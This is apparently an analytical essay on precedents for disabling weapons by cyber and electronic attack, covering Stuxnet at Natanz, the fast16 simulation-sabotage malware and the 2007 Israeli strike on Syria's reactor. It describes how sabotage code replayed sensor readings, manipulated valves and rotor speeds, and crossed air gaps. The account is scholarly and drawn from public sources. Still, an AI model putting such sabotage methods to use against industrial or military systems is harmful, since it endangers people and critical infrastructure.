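# Precedents for disabling enemy weapons by cyber and electronic attack before they are used

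## What it means to disable weapons before they are used

Most modern weapons depend on computers and radio links. An anti-aircraft missile is little use if its radar cannot find the aircraft, and a nuclear missile cannot be used to retaliate if the launch order never arrives. A state that corrupts the software or blocks the signals can therefore stop a weapon without blowing it up, and can try to do so before anyone fires it.

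Much of what outsiders know about such operations comes from seven cases. The oldest is an American Cold War plan to disrupt Soviet command links. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, and Syria's air defences failed to stop the aircraft. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, came to light in 2010. Press reports later described American sabotage of North Korean missile tests. Russia attacked Ukraine's military communications as it invaded in 2022. The last two cases are the American raid on Caracas in January 2026 and the campaigns against Iran in 2025 and 2026, in which cyber operations accompanied air power.

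### Cyber attack, electronic attack and bombs

A cyber attack is an operation that changes or destroys software or data in order to stop a system from working as its owner intends. Spying through a network is not an attack. *JP 3-12* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual of cyber operations, makes a similar distinction. It uses "exploitation" for getting into a network, mapping it and staying there, and "attack" for taking some function of a system away from its users. Both begin with the same kind of break-in, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that a defender who finds an intruder in a nuclear network cannot tell whether the code is there to spy or to do damage.

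In a cyber attack, access is the way in, whether through a network, a supplier, a person or a radio receiver. The payload is the code that does the damage once it arrives.

Electronic attack uses radio energy to jam or deceive radars and communications. It is much older than cyber attack, and armies have used it for about as long as they have had radios.

An air-defence radar sends out radio pulses, which bounce back when they hit an aircraft. A computer works out the aircraft's position from the direction and delay of the echo, then sends it to an operator's screen and a missile battery. An attacker can stop this process in at least three ways.

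A bomb that wrecks a radar's antenna keeps the radar out of action until someone replaces the antenna. A photograph will usually show the damage, but an aircraft or missile has to reach the radar first.

A jammer disrupts a radar without damaging its antenna. It transmits noise on the radar's frequency to drown out the echo, or sends false echoes so that the radar's computer plots aircraft that do not exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) gives the example of using jamming to let attacking aircraft enter defended airspace. The effect ends when the jammer stops transmitting or moves out of range, and an operator who sees a screen full of noise knows that something is wrong.

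A cyber attack targets the computer. Altered software might hide certain aircraft from the screen, replay an empty sky, or crash. Nobody has to be near the hill at the time, but someone must have already put code into that particular computer. The effect lasts only until the operators notice and restore the software.

In practice, cyber and electronic attack overlap. Radios can carry code into a network that has no connection to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare* (2019), and the US Air Force has used the EC-130H, an aircraft built to jam radars and communications, to send code to wireless devices. Outside observers cannot always tell which method an attacker used. Pearsall (2025), a legal scholar, thinks that in the Syrian case one or the other gave the air defences a false picture of the sky, and that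 either would have had the same effect.

Whether a radar was disabled by jamming or by code matters a good deal for the lessons drawn from a case, even if it makes no difference to a pilot. Jamming needs a transmitter within reach of every radar, whereas code can be copied with almost no effort. The Joint Chiefs note that similar equipment around the world shares similar flaws, so one attacker may be able to hit many targets at once with the same malware. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they share one flaw. A cyber attack could in principle affect a whole country's forces this way, but a case that turns out to have been jamming is poor evidence that one would.

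*JP 3-12* also defines terms for how much an attack achieved. Degrading a target removes some percentage of its capacity, disrupting it stops it completely for a time, and destroying it stops it beyond repair, at least for the length of the conflict. Press accounts tend to use "disabled" for all three, although an air defence network that has lost a fifth of its radars for a week is in a very different condition from one that stops working entirely for an hour.

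### The steps of an operation

A cyber attack on a weapon has six steps, which happen roughly in sequence. An electronic attack has fewer of the same steps.

1. Learn the target. The attacker has to find out what equipment the enemy uses and what software runs on it. Lindsay adds something less obvious, the habits of the people around the machine, since a crew that loses its main system may get by with a telephone. In electronic attack this step consists of listening: forces record the enemy's radar and radio transmissions to work out how to avoid, jam or deceive them, as the Congressional Research Service describes.

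2. Gain access. Sensitive military systems often sit on an isolated network, one with no connection to the internet (the trade term is "air-gapped"). That closes one door. Staff still plug in phones, laptops and memory sticks, a weakness that Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, describe as common, and parts still arrive from suppliers who may have an enemy among them.

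3. Build and test a payload. A nuclear weapon design can go through trials on a range, after which every copy should behave alike. Almost every cyber operation, by contrast, needs custom engineering for its target, Lindsay writes, and commanders will want a rehearsal before they rely on it. Where the enemy has several different types of aircraft or missile, the attacker needs a separate way in and a separate flaw for each, according to Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*.

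4. Keep access until needed. Code may sit unused in a missile's control system for months or years. Meanwhile the owner may replace a router or reorganise the network for reasons that have nothing to do with security, and the Joint Chiefs warn that an attacker can lose its reach "at any time" in this way. War makes things worse. Damaged systems get rerouted, and crews switch to reserve modes that they have kept hidden in peacetime.

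5. Trigger it. The moment usually has to match some other event, such as the arrival of aircraft. Using the payload may also reveal how it works and spoil it for next time. A warned defender can defeat cyber capabilities quickly, which is why some scholars cited in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expect states to favour them as first-strike weapons.

6. Confirm the effect. Bombs leave craters. The first effects of a cyber operation are "often subtle", in the words of US doctrine that the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* reproduces, and judging what follows from them takes a large intelligence effort. If the code is meant to make a screen look normal, the attacker needs some independent way of knowing that the screen is wrong.

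The list explains why these operations take longer than their reputation suggests. Stuxnet took years to prepare and affected only the production of nuclear fuel, so Lindsay expects an attack on a working nuclear force to be harder. He also expects any state that tries one to keep other forces ready in case the code fails. That seems right, and it means a successful operation seldom tests the code by itself. If bombers were waiting to hit the same radar, their safe return is weak evidence that the software worked.

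### What the attacker goes after

The choice of target fixes how long the effect has to last and what happens if it fails.

An attack on the plant that makes a weapon delays production. The enemy has nothing to fire yet, so the attacker can work over months and can tolerate a failure. Stuxnet was an attack of this kind, and it is the only one of the seven cases in which code damaged the plant itself.

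An attack on the defences that protect a weapon creates an opening for something else, usually aircraft. Military planners call this suppression of air defences. It means keeping radars and anti-aircraft missiles from working for as long as an air operation needs, which may be under an hour. The Syrian strike, the Caracas raid and, mostly, the Iranian campaigns are examples, although the defences in Caracas protected a head of state rather than a weapon. The attackers in Syria and Iran also wanted to eliminate nuclear plants, but they used bombs for that.

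An attack on the weapon itself, or on its command links, has to work at the moment when the enemy tries to fire. This category includes the North Korean missile tests, the Cold War plan, and a modern wargame that put players in a similar position. Russia's operations in Ukraine belong partly here, because they struck military communications, and partly under air defences. Schneider ranks sabotage of the weapons themselves among the hardest and most dangerous cyber operations, because the attacker would have to corrupt components such as semiconductors in the supply chain years ahead. Even the North Korean case is a less demanding version of the problem, because nobody's survival depends on whether a missile works in a test.

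### Left of launch, second strike, disarming strike

"Left of launch" is the US military's phrase for stopping a missile before the enemy fires it. The phrase refers to a timeline running from left to right. Interceptors work to the right of the launch, and each missile stopped before then is one fewer for them to hit. The Department of Defense's *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability* (2017) makes clear that the term covers bombs as well as cyberattacks and jamming, and that it applies both before and during a war. The department told Congress that the attacks should be combined with the suppression of air defences and with fighter cover, and that even then nobody could guarantee complete success. An analyst quoted by The Washington Times (2025) gave enemy adaptation as one reason electronic disruption may become less effective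 during combat.

Partial success is still worth having against missiles with ordinary warheads. It is worth much less against nuclear ones.

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive an attack. Deterrence between nuclear states depends on each side believing that the other can "absorb a first strike and still return a nuclear response" (Sisson, 2021). Each side therefore spreads its weapons among submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles in the hope that some will survive.

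A disarming strike is an attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. Cold War planners thought of it mainly as a nuclear attack on nuclear weapons. A strike could instead target the nuclear command system, which consists of the sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and order their forces to act. If the order cannot get through, even an intact missile is no threat until communications are restored. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a set on new technology and nuclear stability, Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin (2026) raise the possibility that non-nuclear means could paralyse a second strike in this way.

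A disarming strike has to meet a far higher standard of success than an air force's normal operations. An air raid can go ahead even if one enemy radar still works, but if a disarming strike against a peer state (one with forces and technical skill comparable to the attacker's) misses one submarine, the attacker may lose several cities.

### Four grades of evidence

Governments hide these operations, and sometimes they exaggerate them. The evidence comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest.

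- Recovered code or physical traces. Outside experts can take malware apart and see what it would do. Stuxnet is the best example. Code alone still does not reveal how much damage followed.
- Official acknowledgement. The US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026, Trinkunas and Lin note. Officials who admit to an operation rarely explain it, and they have reasons to make it sound impressive.
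- Anonymous officials in the press. Much of the North Korean story rests on a report in The New York Times in March 2017. C4ISRNET's *Joint Staff links cyber ops to countering air missile threats* (2017) sets beside it a public remark by General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior US officer, about using "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack" against missiles. His remark is an acknowledgement that a programme existed. It is no evidence that any particular missile failed because of it.
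- Inference from outcomes. A missile blew up, or a radar did not raise the alarm, and so somebody must have interfered. Missiles also blow up by themselves. Lewis and Unal observe that even the state that launched the missile may never learn whether it had a design flaw, an ordinary malfunction or an enemy to blame.

Evidence is graded separately for each claim in a case. Officials have acknowledged that the United States used cyber operations over Caracas, but the evidence for how much difference they made may be weaker. Most of the confusion about these cases comes from treating good evidence that an operation took place as evidence that it worked.

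Some writers expect advanced AI to let one great power disarm another through cyber and electronic attack. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines "superhuman hacking abilities that could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries". In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two sceptics reply that nobody can test such an attack on the real target. No state is publicly known to have tried one against a peer, so the seven cases are the nearest evidence available for judging how well founded the expectation is.

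## Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet is the best documented of the seven cases and the furthest from a battlefield. It targeted a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, and researchers generally attribute the attack to the United States and Israel. The centrifuges it attacked were already breaking down on their own.

### A fragile machine

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for a power reactor and to around 90 percent for a weapon. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight.

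Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a fast-spinning, thin-walled cylinder called a rotor. Molecules carrying uranium-238 are less than one percent heavier than those carrying uranium-235, so they crowd slightly closer to the wall and leave the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many of them into a cascade, a series of stages in which each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. During the Stuxnet years a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, according to Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). Langner, a security consultant who specialises in industrial control systems, analysed both Stuxnet's code and the plant's design, which he worked out largely from footage on Iranian television.

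The part of a centrifuge most at risk of failing is the rotor. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, ran at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. At its rated speed the rotor wall moved at 334 metres a second, and the aluminium breaks at about 440 to 450. These figures come from Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme. As a rotor speeds up, it also passes through several critical speeds, at each of which it vibrates and may break. Higher gas pressure is also a hazard because it puts more load on the wall, and at about 100 millibar the uranium hexafluoride turns solid.

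Iran never got the IR-1 centrifuge to run reliably. The design was European, from around 1970, and reached Iran through A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear trafficker who stole it. Langner estimates that the machines did at best half the work they should have, probably because Iran kept the gas pressure low to reduce stress on the rotors. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, said Iran could lose up to ten percent of its centrifuges a year in normal operation.

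Iran coped with breakdowns by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by adding an unusual safety system. When a sensor detected vibration, valves isolated that centrifuge from the cascade, and staff could replace it while the others kept spinning. If several centrifuges in one stage were isolated and the pressure began to rise, an exhaust valve released gas. The system more or less worked, but it also meant that an operator at Natanz who saw a failed centrifuge on the screen had no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

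### Pressure, then speed

Stuxnet had two payloads, which the attackers used in different years against different parts of the plant.

The pressure payload, from 2007, attacked the safety system. The code ran on the controllers that operated the valves, between the sensors and Iran's own program, and usually passed the signals along unchanged. When the plant reached certain conditions, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them to the control room in a loop. Meanwhile it shut the valves at both ends of the cascade, so that gas flowed in and could not get out. The exhaust valves should then have opened, but in Langner's reconstruction they stayed closed because the code had altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure looked normal.

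The code tracked the condition of the centrifuges and stopped the attack before it caused catastrophic damage. One controller handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, and solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of them at once. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out sooner, and preferably to fail at some other time, when nobody would connect the failure with the attack.

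The speed payload, from 2009, was much cruder and targeted the motors. It was meant to drive the rotors to 84,600 revolutions a minute, about a third above normal, in a fifteen-minute run. Roughly a month later, a fifty-minute run was meant to slow them almost to a standstill and speed them up again, taking them back through the critical speeds. Albright and colleagues calculate that the top speed would have moved the rotor wall at 443 metres a second, the speed at which the aluminium fails. They doubt that the rotors got there, because fifteen minutes may have been too short. The later run may also have slowed the rotors by less than a fifth before the time ran out.

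According to Langner, only the pressure payload replayed recorded readings to the control room. Popular accounts usually combine this replay with the runaway rotors, which he calls a misconception. The speed payload suspended Iran's control program, leaving the last normal speed in the controller's memory for any display to read. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked fine. Langner thinks that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together if they had taken off their ear protectors.

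### Into an isolated network

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet. The 2007 version of Stuxnet could barely spread by itself, so somebody had to carry it in, on a memory stick or on a laptop that engineers used to program the controllers.

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has given two accounts of who brought the Stuxnet code into the complex. In the first, summarised in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer who entered the complex several times as a technician. He collected details of the computers that controlled the centrifuges, the Americans and Israelis adapted the code to fit, and he returned with it on a USB stick around September 2007. Four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch role to the newspaper. In the second account, from January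 2024, a Dutch engineer may have used a water pump to get the code in, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware ...* (2024). Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the dispute that followed in the Netherlands over how much the Dutch services had known and whether they had properly informed ministers or parliament.

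The evidence for this is no stronger than press reports based on intelligence sources, and the carrier's identity remains unsettled. The accounts agree that a person took the code inside, as the design of the 2007 version would suggest.

By 2009 the attackers seem to have lost that route, or to have needed machines that their agent could not reach. The new version could copy itself across local networks and through USB sticks. It exploited several "zero-days", flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about, and used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software. NL Times reports that the attackers released it into five Iranian companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities. They could then rely on contractors, who were less careful about security than the plant, to carry it in when they connected their laptops to the plant's most sensitive equipment.

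### A thousand centrifuges

The evidence of damage comes from IAEA inspectors, who counted centrifuges at Natanz and published the totals every quarter. They were not looking for sabotage, but Albright and colleagues later analyzed the figures and found the problems concentrated in module A26, a block of 18 cascades.

| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
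| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 (by subtraction) | 11 |

The eleven disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The number installed across the plant peaked at 8,692.

That is a lot even for the IR-1. At ten percent a year, a plant of that size would lose about 870 centrifuges annually, or a little over 200 in three months. Something unusual happened in A26, and there is good reason in the code to suspect Stuxnet. One of its attack sequences returns the motors to 1,064 hertz. In 2008, before Stuxnet was publicly known, a government official had separately told the institute that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency.

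The evidence for the link is still circumstantial. Stuxnet attacked only where it found enough frequency converters, the devices that set motor speed, of two particular makes, and in 2010 the institute could not confirm that Natanz used either. A batch of badly made centrifuges might also have failed together, although that would not explain why they ran for so long first. Langner has no doubt about what the attackers intended, but he points out that no outsider knows how many controllers they infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause. There is even less evidence about the effect of the pressure payload in 2007 and 2008.

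Between November 2009 and February 2010, the period in which the centrifuges broke, Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly, and it stayed at the higher rate for months afterwards. Part of the reason may be that the cascades Iran disconnected had not been producing anything at the time, since the table shows that the six cascades enriching in November were still enriching in February. Albright and colleagues add that operators may have rushed replacements into the working cascades. But they also found that output was far below what the IR-1's designers intended, and that in 2010 Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product, although they could not tell whether Stuxnet was responsible for that.

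Langner puts the delay to Iran's programme at two years, while the historian of technology Rebecca Slayton puts it at under three months in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017). The production figures fit the shorter estimate much better, and Langner accepts that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce Iran's output. The two-year estimate depends on how much uranium Iran would have made if its centrifuges had worked properly, which they never had. The plant might have expanded faster without Stuxnet. In August 2010 six cascades in A26 were still out of use, but by that November inspectors found Iran feeding gas into about 1,000 more centrifuges than before, so the visible damage lasted about a year.

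### What it cost

Preparation began at least two years before the code reached Natanz. In November 2005 the attackers registered the internet domains they later used to communicate with the code, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* (2026), by Kim Zetter, a journalist who also wrote a book on Stuxnet. Early in 2006 they ran a sabotage test in the United States. President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results.

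Langner infers from the complexity of the code that the attackers must have replicated part of Iran's secret plant to test it, with a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, since empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. Once inside the controllers, the attackers used ordinary features of the Siemens equipment and needed no exotic flaws. The equipment could not check whether an instruction came from a legitimate engineer.

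Nobody has published accounts showing what Stuxnet cost. Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) gives the most careful estimate, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for the attackers and tens of millions for Iran. Slayton calls these order-of-magnitude figures and says the estimate was meant largely to show how uncertain they are. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters between the political scientists Lindsay and Kello, Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum leaves out the staff, equipment and experience that the American and Israeli agencies already had. The 2024 Dutch account puts the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, which some security researchers find hard to believe.

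Most of the money spent on Stuxnet probably went on people. Slayton thinks the main expense was traditional espionage, because the settings that governed gas pressure at Natanz were the sort of thing engineers know but seldom write down. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Defence cost Iran little. It had relied on default passwords and left some publicly known flaws unfixed, and once Stuxnet was out, security companies around the world analysed it and supplied fixes for free.

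The cost may not have mattered much to either side. Slayton estimates that Iran valued its nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel valued its absence, at something like $10 billion a year.

### Discovery

In 2007 somebody uploaded a copy of the pressure version to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. None of them flagged the file, which resembled an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers. Researchers recognised it only about six years later, helped by what they had learned from its successor.

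The 2009 version used stolen certificates and several Windows flaws, which were bound to interest any researcher who came across them. VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, found it in 2010. By then Stuxnet was on its way to infecting roughly 100,000 computers around the world.

Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz through contractors, who took infected laptops to their other clients, whose networks had remote connections to still other companies. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let it "escape" when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. He says this cannot have happened, because the controllers held only the payload and none of the code that made copies. Infected computers reported their addresses to the attackers' servers, so the attackers could watch the spread and presumably accepted it. They could not call off the attack, because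 the code had no instruction that would remove it from an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider cut the connection to the servers.

In mid-November 2010 Iran briefly halted enrichment at Natanz without explaining why, possibly to clean its computers. Later that month President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Slayton judges that the attack probably hardened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium, and that it spurred Iran to build up its own cyber forces, for attack as well as defence. The attackers did gain one lingering benefit, because according to Zero Day, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment even after they knew about Stuxnet.

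### fast16

Another example of malware like Stuxnet is fast16, which dates from about 2005. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of it in April 2026. One of its researchers had found a sample in 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose for years, until he and a colleague used AI. A month after the analysis came out, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions.

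fast16 left the car crashes alone. It interfered only when the program was simulating the detonation of high explosives, and, in most versions, only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium is normally about 19. Symantec says that it can pass 30 only under the shock of an implosion, which is how one kind of nuclear bomb sets off its chain reaction. At that point fast16 began to lower the pressure figures that the program reported. It also copied itself to other computers on the local network, so an engineer who distrusted the answer and tried a different machine would have got the same one.

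David Albright, who led the 2010 report on Natanz, told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium suggest Iran was the target, though he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The United States or an ally is suspected of being behind fast16 because a stolen American intelligence tool, leaked in 2017, contained the name. Both inferences are reasonable but unproven.

The purpose of fast16 is clear from the code, but its effect is unknown. Albright thinks it made working bomb designs appear to fail. Symantec leaves open whether it might have done the opposite, or only produced results that an expert would find strange. The code covers up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers, baffled by their results, went back to software they trusted, and the attackers then covered that version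 too. If so, somebody was telling the attackers what the engineers had installed.

Fast16 and Stuxnet were in development at overlapping times, and both caused slow, confusing trouble rather than a sudden breakdown. Zero Day treats them as probably parts of one campaign, which makes the attackers' restraint look more like a policy than an accident of one program's design.

### The argument over its limits

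Writers on cyber conflict have drawn opposite lessons from Natanz. In a 2013 article in *Security Studies*, Lindsay used the case to argue against what he calls the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet gives weak states and groups an advantage over strong ones, that attack is getting easier and defence harder, and that deterrence fails when attackers can stay anonymous. He thinks Stuxnet supports the opposite of all three claims.

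The attackers were a superpower and a close ally with excellent intelligence services, yet they only slightly slowed enrichment by a much weaker state. Turning a break-in into physical damage was hard, which gave the defender a better chance than people had assumed, even though it used default passwords. Lindsay argues that cyber attacks appeal most when deterrence is working, that is, when a state has reasons to avoid open force. Israel had proposed bombing Natanz, and Slayton notes that the United States wanted to avoid this. Natanz was bombed in 2025.

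The attackers may have limited the damage deliberately. Langner writes that they "could have broken the victim's neck" but chose repeated choking instead. The pressure payload could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller. The speed payload could have switched off the safety system with a few lines of code that the attackers had already written, but it did not. If so, the figure of 1,000 centrifuges reflects the attackers' choice and is not an upper limit on what such code could do.

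Lindsay answers in the letters that the attackers had to hold back. Because Stuxnet "relied on secrecy to accomplish anything at all", they could do only as much damage as Iran would blame on bad luck. Kello responds that past attacks do not show the limit of what is possible, and that the absence of worse ones may mean only that states fear retaliation. He says nobody concludes from the absence of nuclear attacks that nuclear weapons are harmless. The comparison is partly fair, but people saw at Hiroshima what nuclear weapons can do, and no cyber attack has yet demonstrated catastrophic damage.

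The reply to Lindsay seems right that an attacker who cared only about a single strike on Natanz could have done much more damage at once than Stuxnet did. But the programme would not necessarily have suffered much more. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 ready to go, and Langner himself thinks that destroying every operating machine at once would have set Iran back by no more than two years. A blunter attack would also still have needed a test cascade and an agent with a USB stick. It would have saved the cost of concealment, perhaps half of the development budget, but the other half of several hundred million dollars is still a great deal to spend on a single plant.

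Langner also disagrees with Lindsay about who could carry out a similar attack. Natanz was a secret, one-of-a-kind plant, whereas power stations and chemical works run on standard equipment from a handful of suppliers. Someone who has learned to attack one of these can attack many, accept that some attempts will fail, and not bother to disguise them. Langner believes that groups far weaker than the United States could therefore do serious damage. Stuxnet cannot settle that question, because its developers tailored it so closely to one target. Over the years Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, for its own reasons, and Langner notes that any such change would have made the pressure payload useless.

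## The 2007 air strike on Syria's reactor

Soon after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, stopping another suspected weapons programme at about the time an agent reportedly carried the first version of Stuxnet into Natanz. All the aircraft returned, although they were ordinary fighters with no stealth features and Syria had one of the densest air-defence systems in the Middle East. Writers on cyber warfare often describe the raid as the first in which a state hacked an enemy's air defences, a claim that may be true but is poorly supported by public evidence.

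### Finding the reactor

The reactor stood at al-Kibar, 900 yards from the Euphrates, in a building that Israeli intelligence nicknamed the Cube. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, describes its discovery. In 2004 the US National Security Agency picked up an unusual number of telephone calls between North Korea's capital and this stretch of desert, and it passed the file to Unit 8200, its Israeli counterpart. American satellites photographed a large structure there in 2006, but analysts did not identify it as nuclear because it had no visible dome. According to Harel and Benn, in *No Longer a Secret*, some senior Israeli intelligence figures regard the years of delay as their worst failure since the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

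In early March 2007 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was out. From a computer there, they copied about three dozen photographs taken inside the Syrian building. Makovsky (2012) bases this account, in *The Silent Strike*, on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. The photographs provided the proof, showing North Korean workers and a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. A top-secret Israeli military intelligence report dated 30 March, which Israel later declassified and Proto Thema quotes, stated that Syria had set up a reactor to produce plutonium. The evidence for the Vienna break-in is stronger than for any other computer operation in the affair, but the break-in was espionage rather than attack.

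American agencies checked the photographs against satellite images and agreed that the building was a reactor. They could not find a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a warhead, so they had only "low confidence" that a weapons programme existed, and President Bush declined to bomb the reactor. Israel wanted to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards might contaminate the Euphrates. It chose a small strike that it would not claim, because it believed that President Bashar al-Assad would not retaliate if he could pretend that nothing much had happened.

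### The raid

Published accounts disagree about which aircraft flew the raid and when they took off. According to Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, the Israeli military's 2018 statement said that eight F-15s left two southern bases at 10.30 p.m. and returned four hours later. WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018) quotes the military as crediting "four F-16 jets". Makovsky writes that four F-15s and four F-16s took off just before midnight. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* also counts four of each, which is probably right, since Israel released pictures of F-16s that took part.

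The route is also in dispute. Makovsky writes that the aircraft flew north over the Mediterranean and then east along the border between Syria and Turkey. The War Zone reports that they crossed Lebanon and nearly all of Syria and left through Turkey. One of the pilots told Arutz Sheva, an Israeli news outlet, that they stayed very close to the ground to avoid enemy radar and climbed only to release their bombs. Between 12.40 and 12.53 a.m. the pilots radioed the code word "Arizona", meaning that they had dropped seventeen tons of explosives on the target. At least ten workers died, and perhaps as many as three dozen.

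Syria's state news agency announced the next day that air-defence units had confronted Israeli planes and forced them to leave after they dropped munitions on empty land. Israeli officials say Syria did not launch a single missile. According to Yaakov Katz's 2010 account in The Jerusalem Post, the Syrians did fire, but only as the aircraft were leaving. Assad later said Israel had hit an unused military building, and he did not retaliate. His government cleared the site before letting IAEA inspectors spend a day there in June 2008. The inspectors still found particles of man-made uranium, and the agency eventually concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

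Israel confirmed the raid on 21 March 2018 and released video and intelligence documents. It disclosed little about how its aircraft had got past Syria's radars beyond their low altitude, which DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018) reports. The War Zone notes that much about the mission remains classified. Every explanation of why Syria's air defences failed therefore rests on unnamed officials or on inference.

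### Jamming, bombs and a network that went quiet

Makovsky spends only one sentence on the method, writing that the Israelis blinded Syria's air defences with "standard electronic scrambling tools". He does not name the officials behind this claim, but he interviewed many officials, and Israel had used the method against Syria before. Katz interviewed the commander of the Israeli air force's electronic warfare squadron for his article. Operators in a large transport aircraft disrupt many radars over a wide area from a distance, while each fighter carries a weaker jammer to protect itself. The squadron needs to know which radars it faces, what frequencies they use and when to jam them. As a junior operator in the 1990s, the commander had jammed Syrian radars one after another during a raid near the Lebanese border. He did not explain what happened in 2007, and Katz notes that Israel had never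 confirmed using electronic warfare that night.

A more dramatic account appeared in the trade magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology in November 2007. *U.S. Electronic Surveillance Monitored Israeli Attack On Syria* (Akel, 2007) reproduces much of it. Unnamed American intelligence analysts told the magazine that the Israelis first struck a single radar site near the Turkish border with electronic attack and precision bombs. The magazine spelled the site's location Tall al-Abuad. Syria's entire radar system then went off the air for a period that included the raid. The analysts said the Israelis had used some "brute force jamming" and had also broken into the air-defence network, both by radio from the air and through links between computers. The United States had advised Israel beforehand on possible weaknesses and monitored Syria's transmissions during the attack, but took no active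 part.

This is the most detailed report of the episode, and its sources may have known a great deal, because anyone recording Syria's transmissions could have noticed when radars stopped transmitting. But a month earlier the magazine had published a different account, carried in ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007). In that account, Assad said the Israelis had bombed a building site at Tall al-Abyad, apparently the same place that the November report identified as the radar site. The reporters may have learned more in the meantime, or two separate events may have been conflated. Other writers, including Katz and one of Oleson's sources, also mention a bombed radar, but they give no sign of having learned of it independently.

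Pinchas Buchris, then director general of Israel's defence ministry, is the Israeli official quoted most often on the subject. He told Aviation Week that he had doubted network attack five years earlier. "But we did it," he said. "Now everything has changed." The remark shows that Israel had built some such capability, but he did not connect it to the raid.

### How a Suter-type attack is said to work

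The October 2007 article introduced a lasting association between the raid and Suter, a secret US Air Force programme for attacking air-defence networks from aircraft. Unnamed people from the American aerospace industry and retired officers said that Israel had used "a technology like" Suter, but did not say that it had Suter itself. Richard Gasparre gave the fullest public description in two 2008 articles for the trade site Airforce Technology. He took the facts of the raid largely from Aviation Week, and he admits to guessing at parts of the technology.

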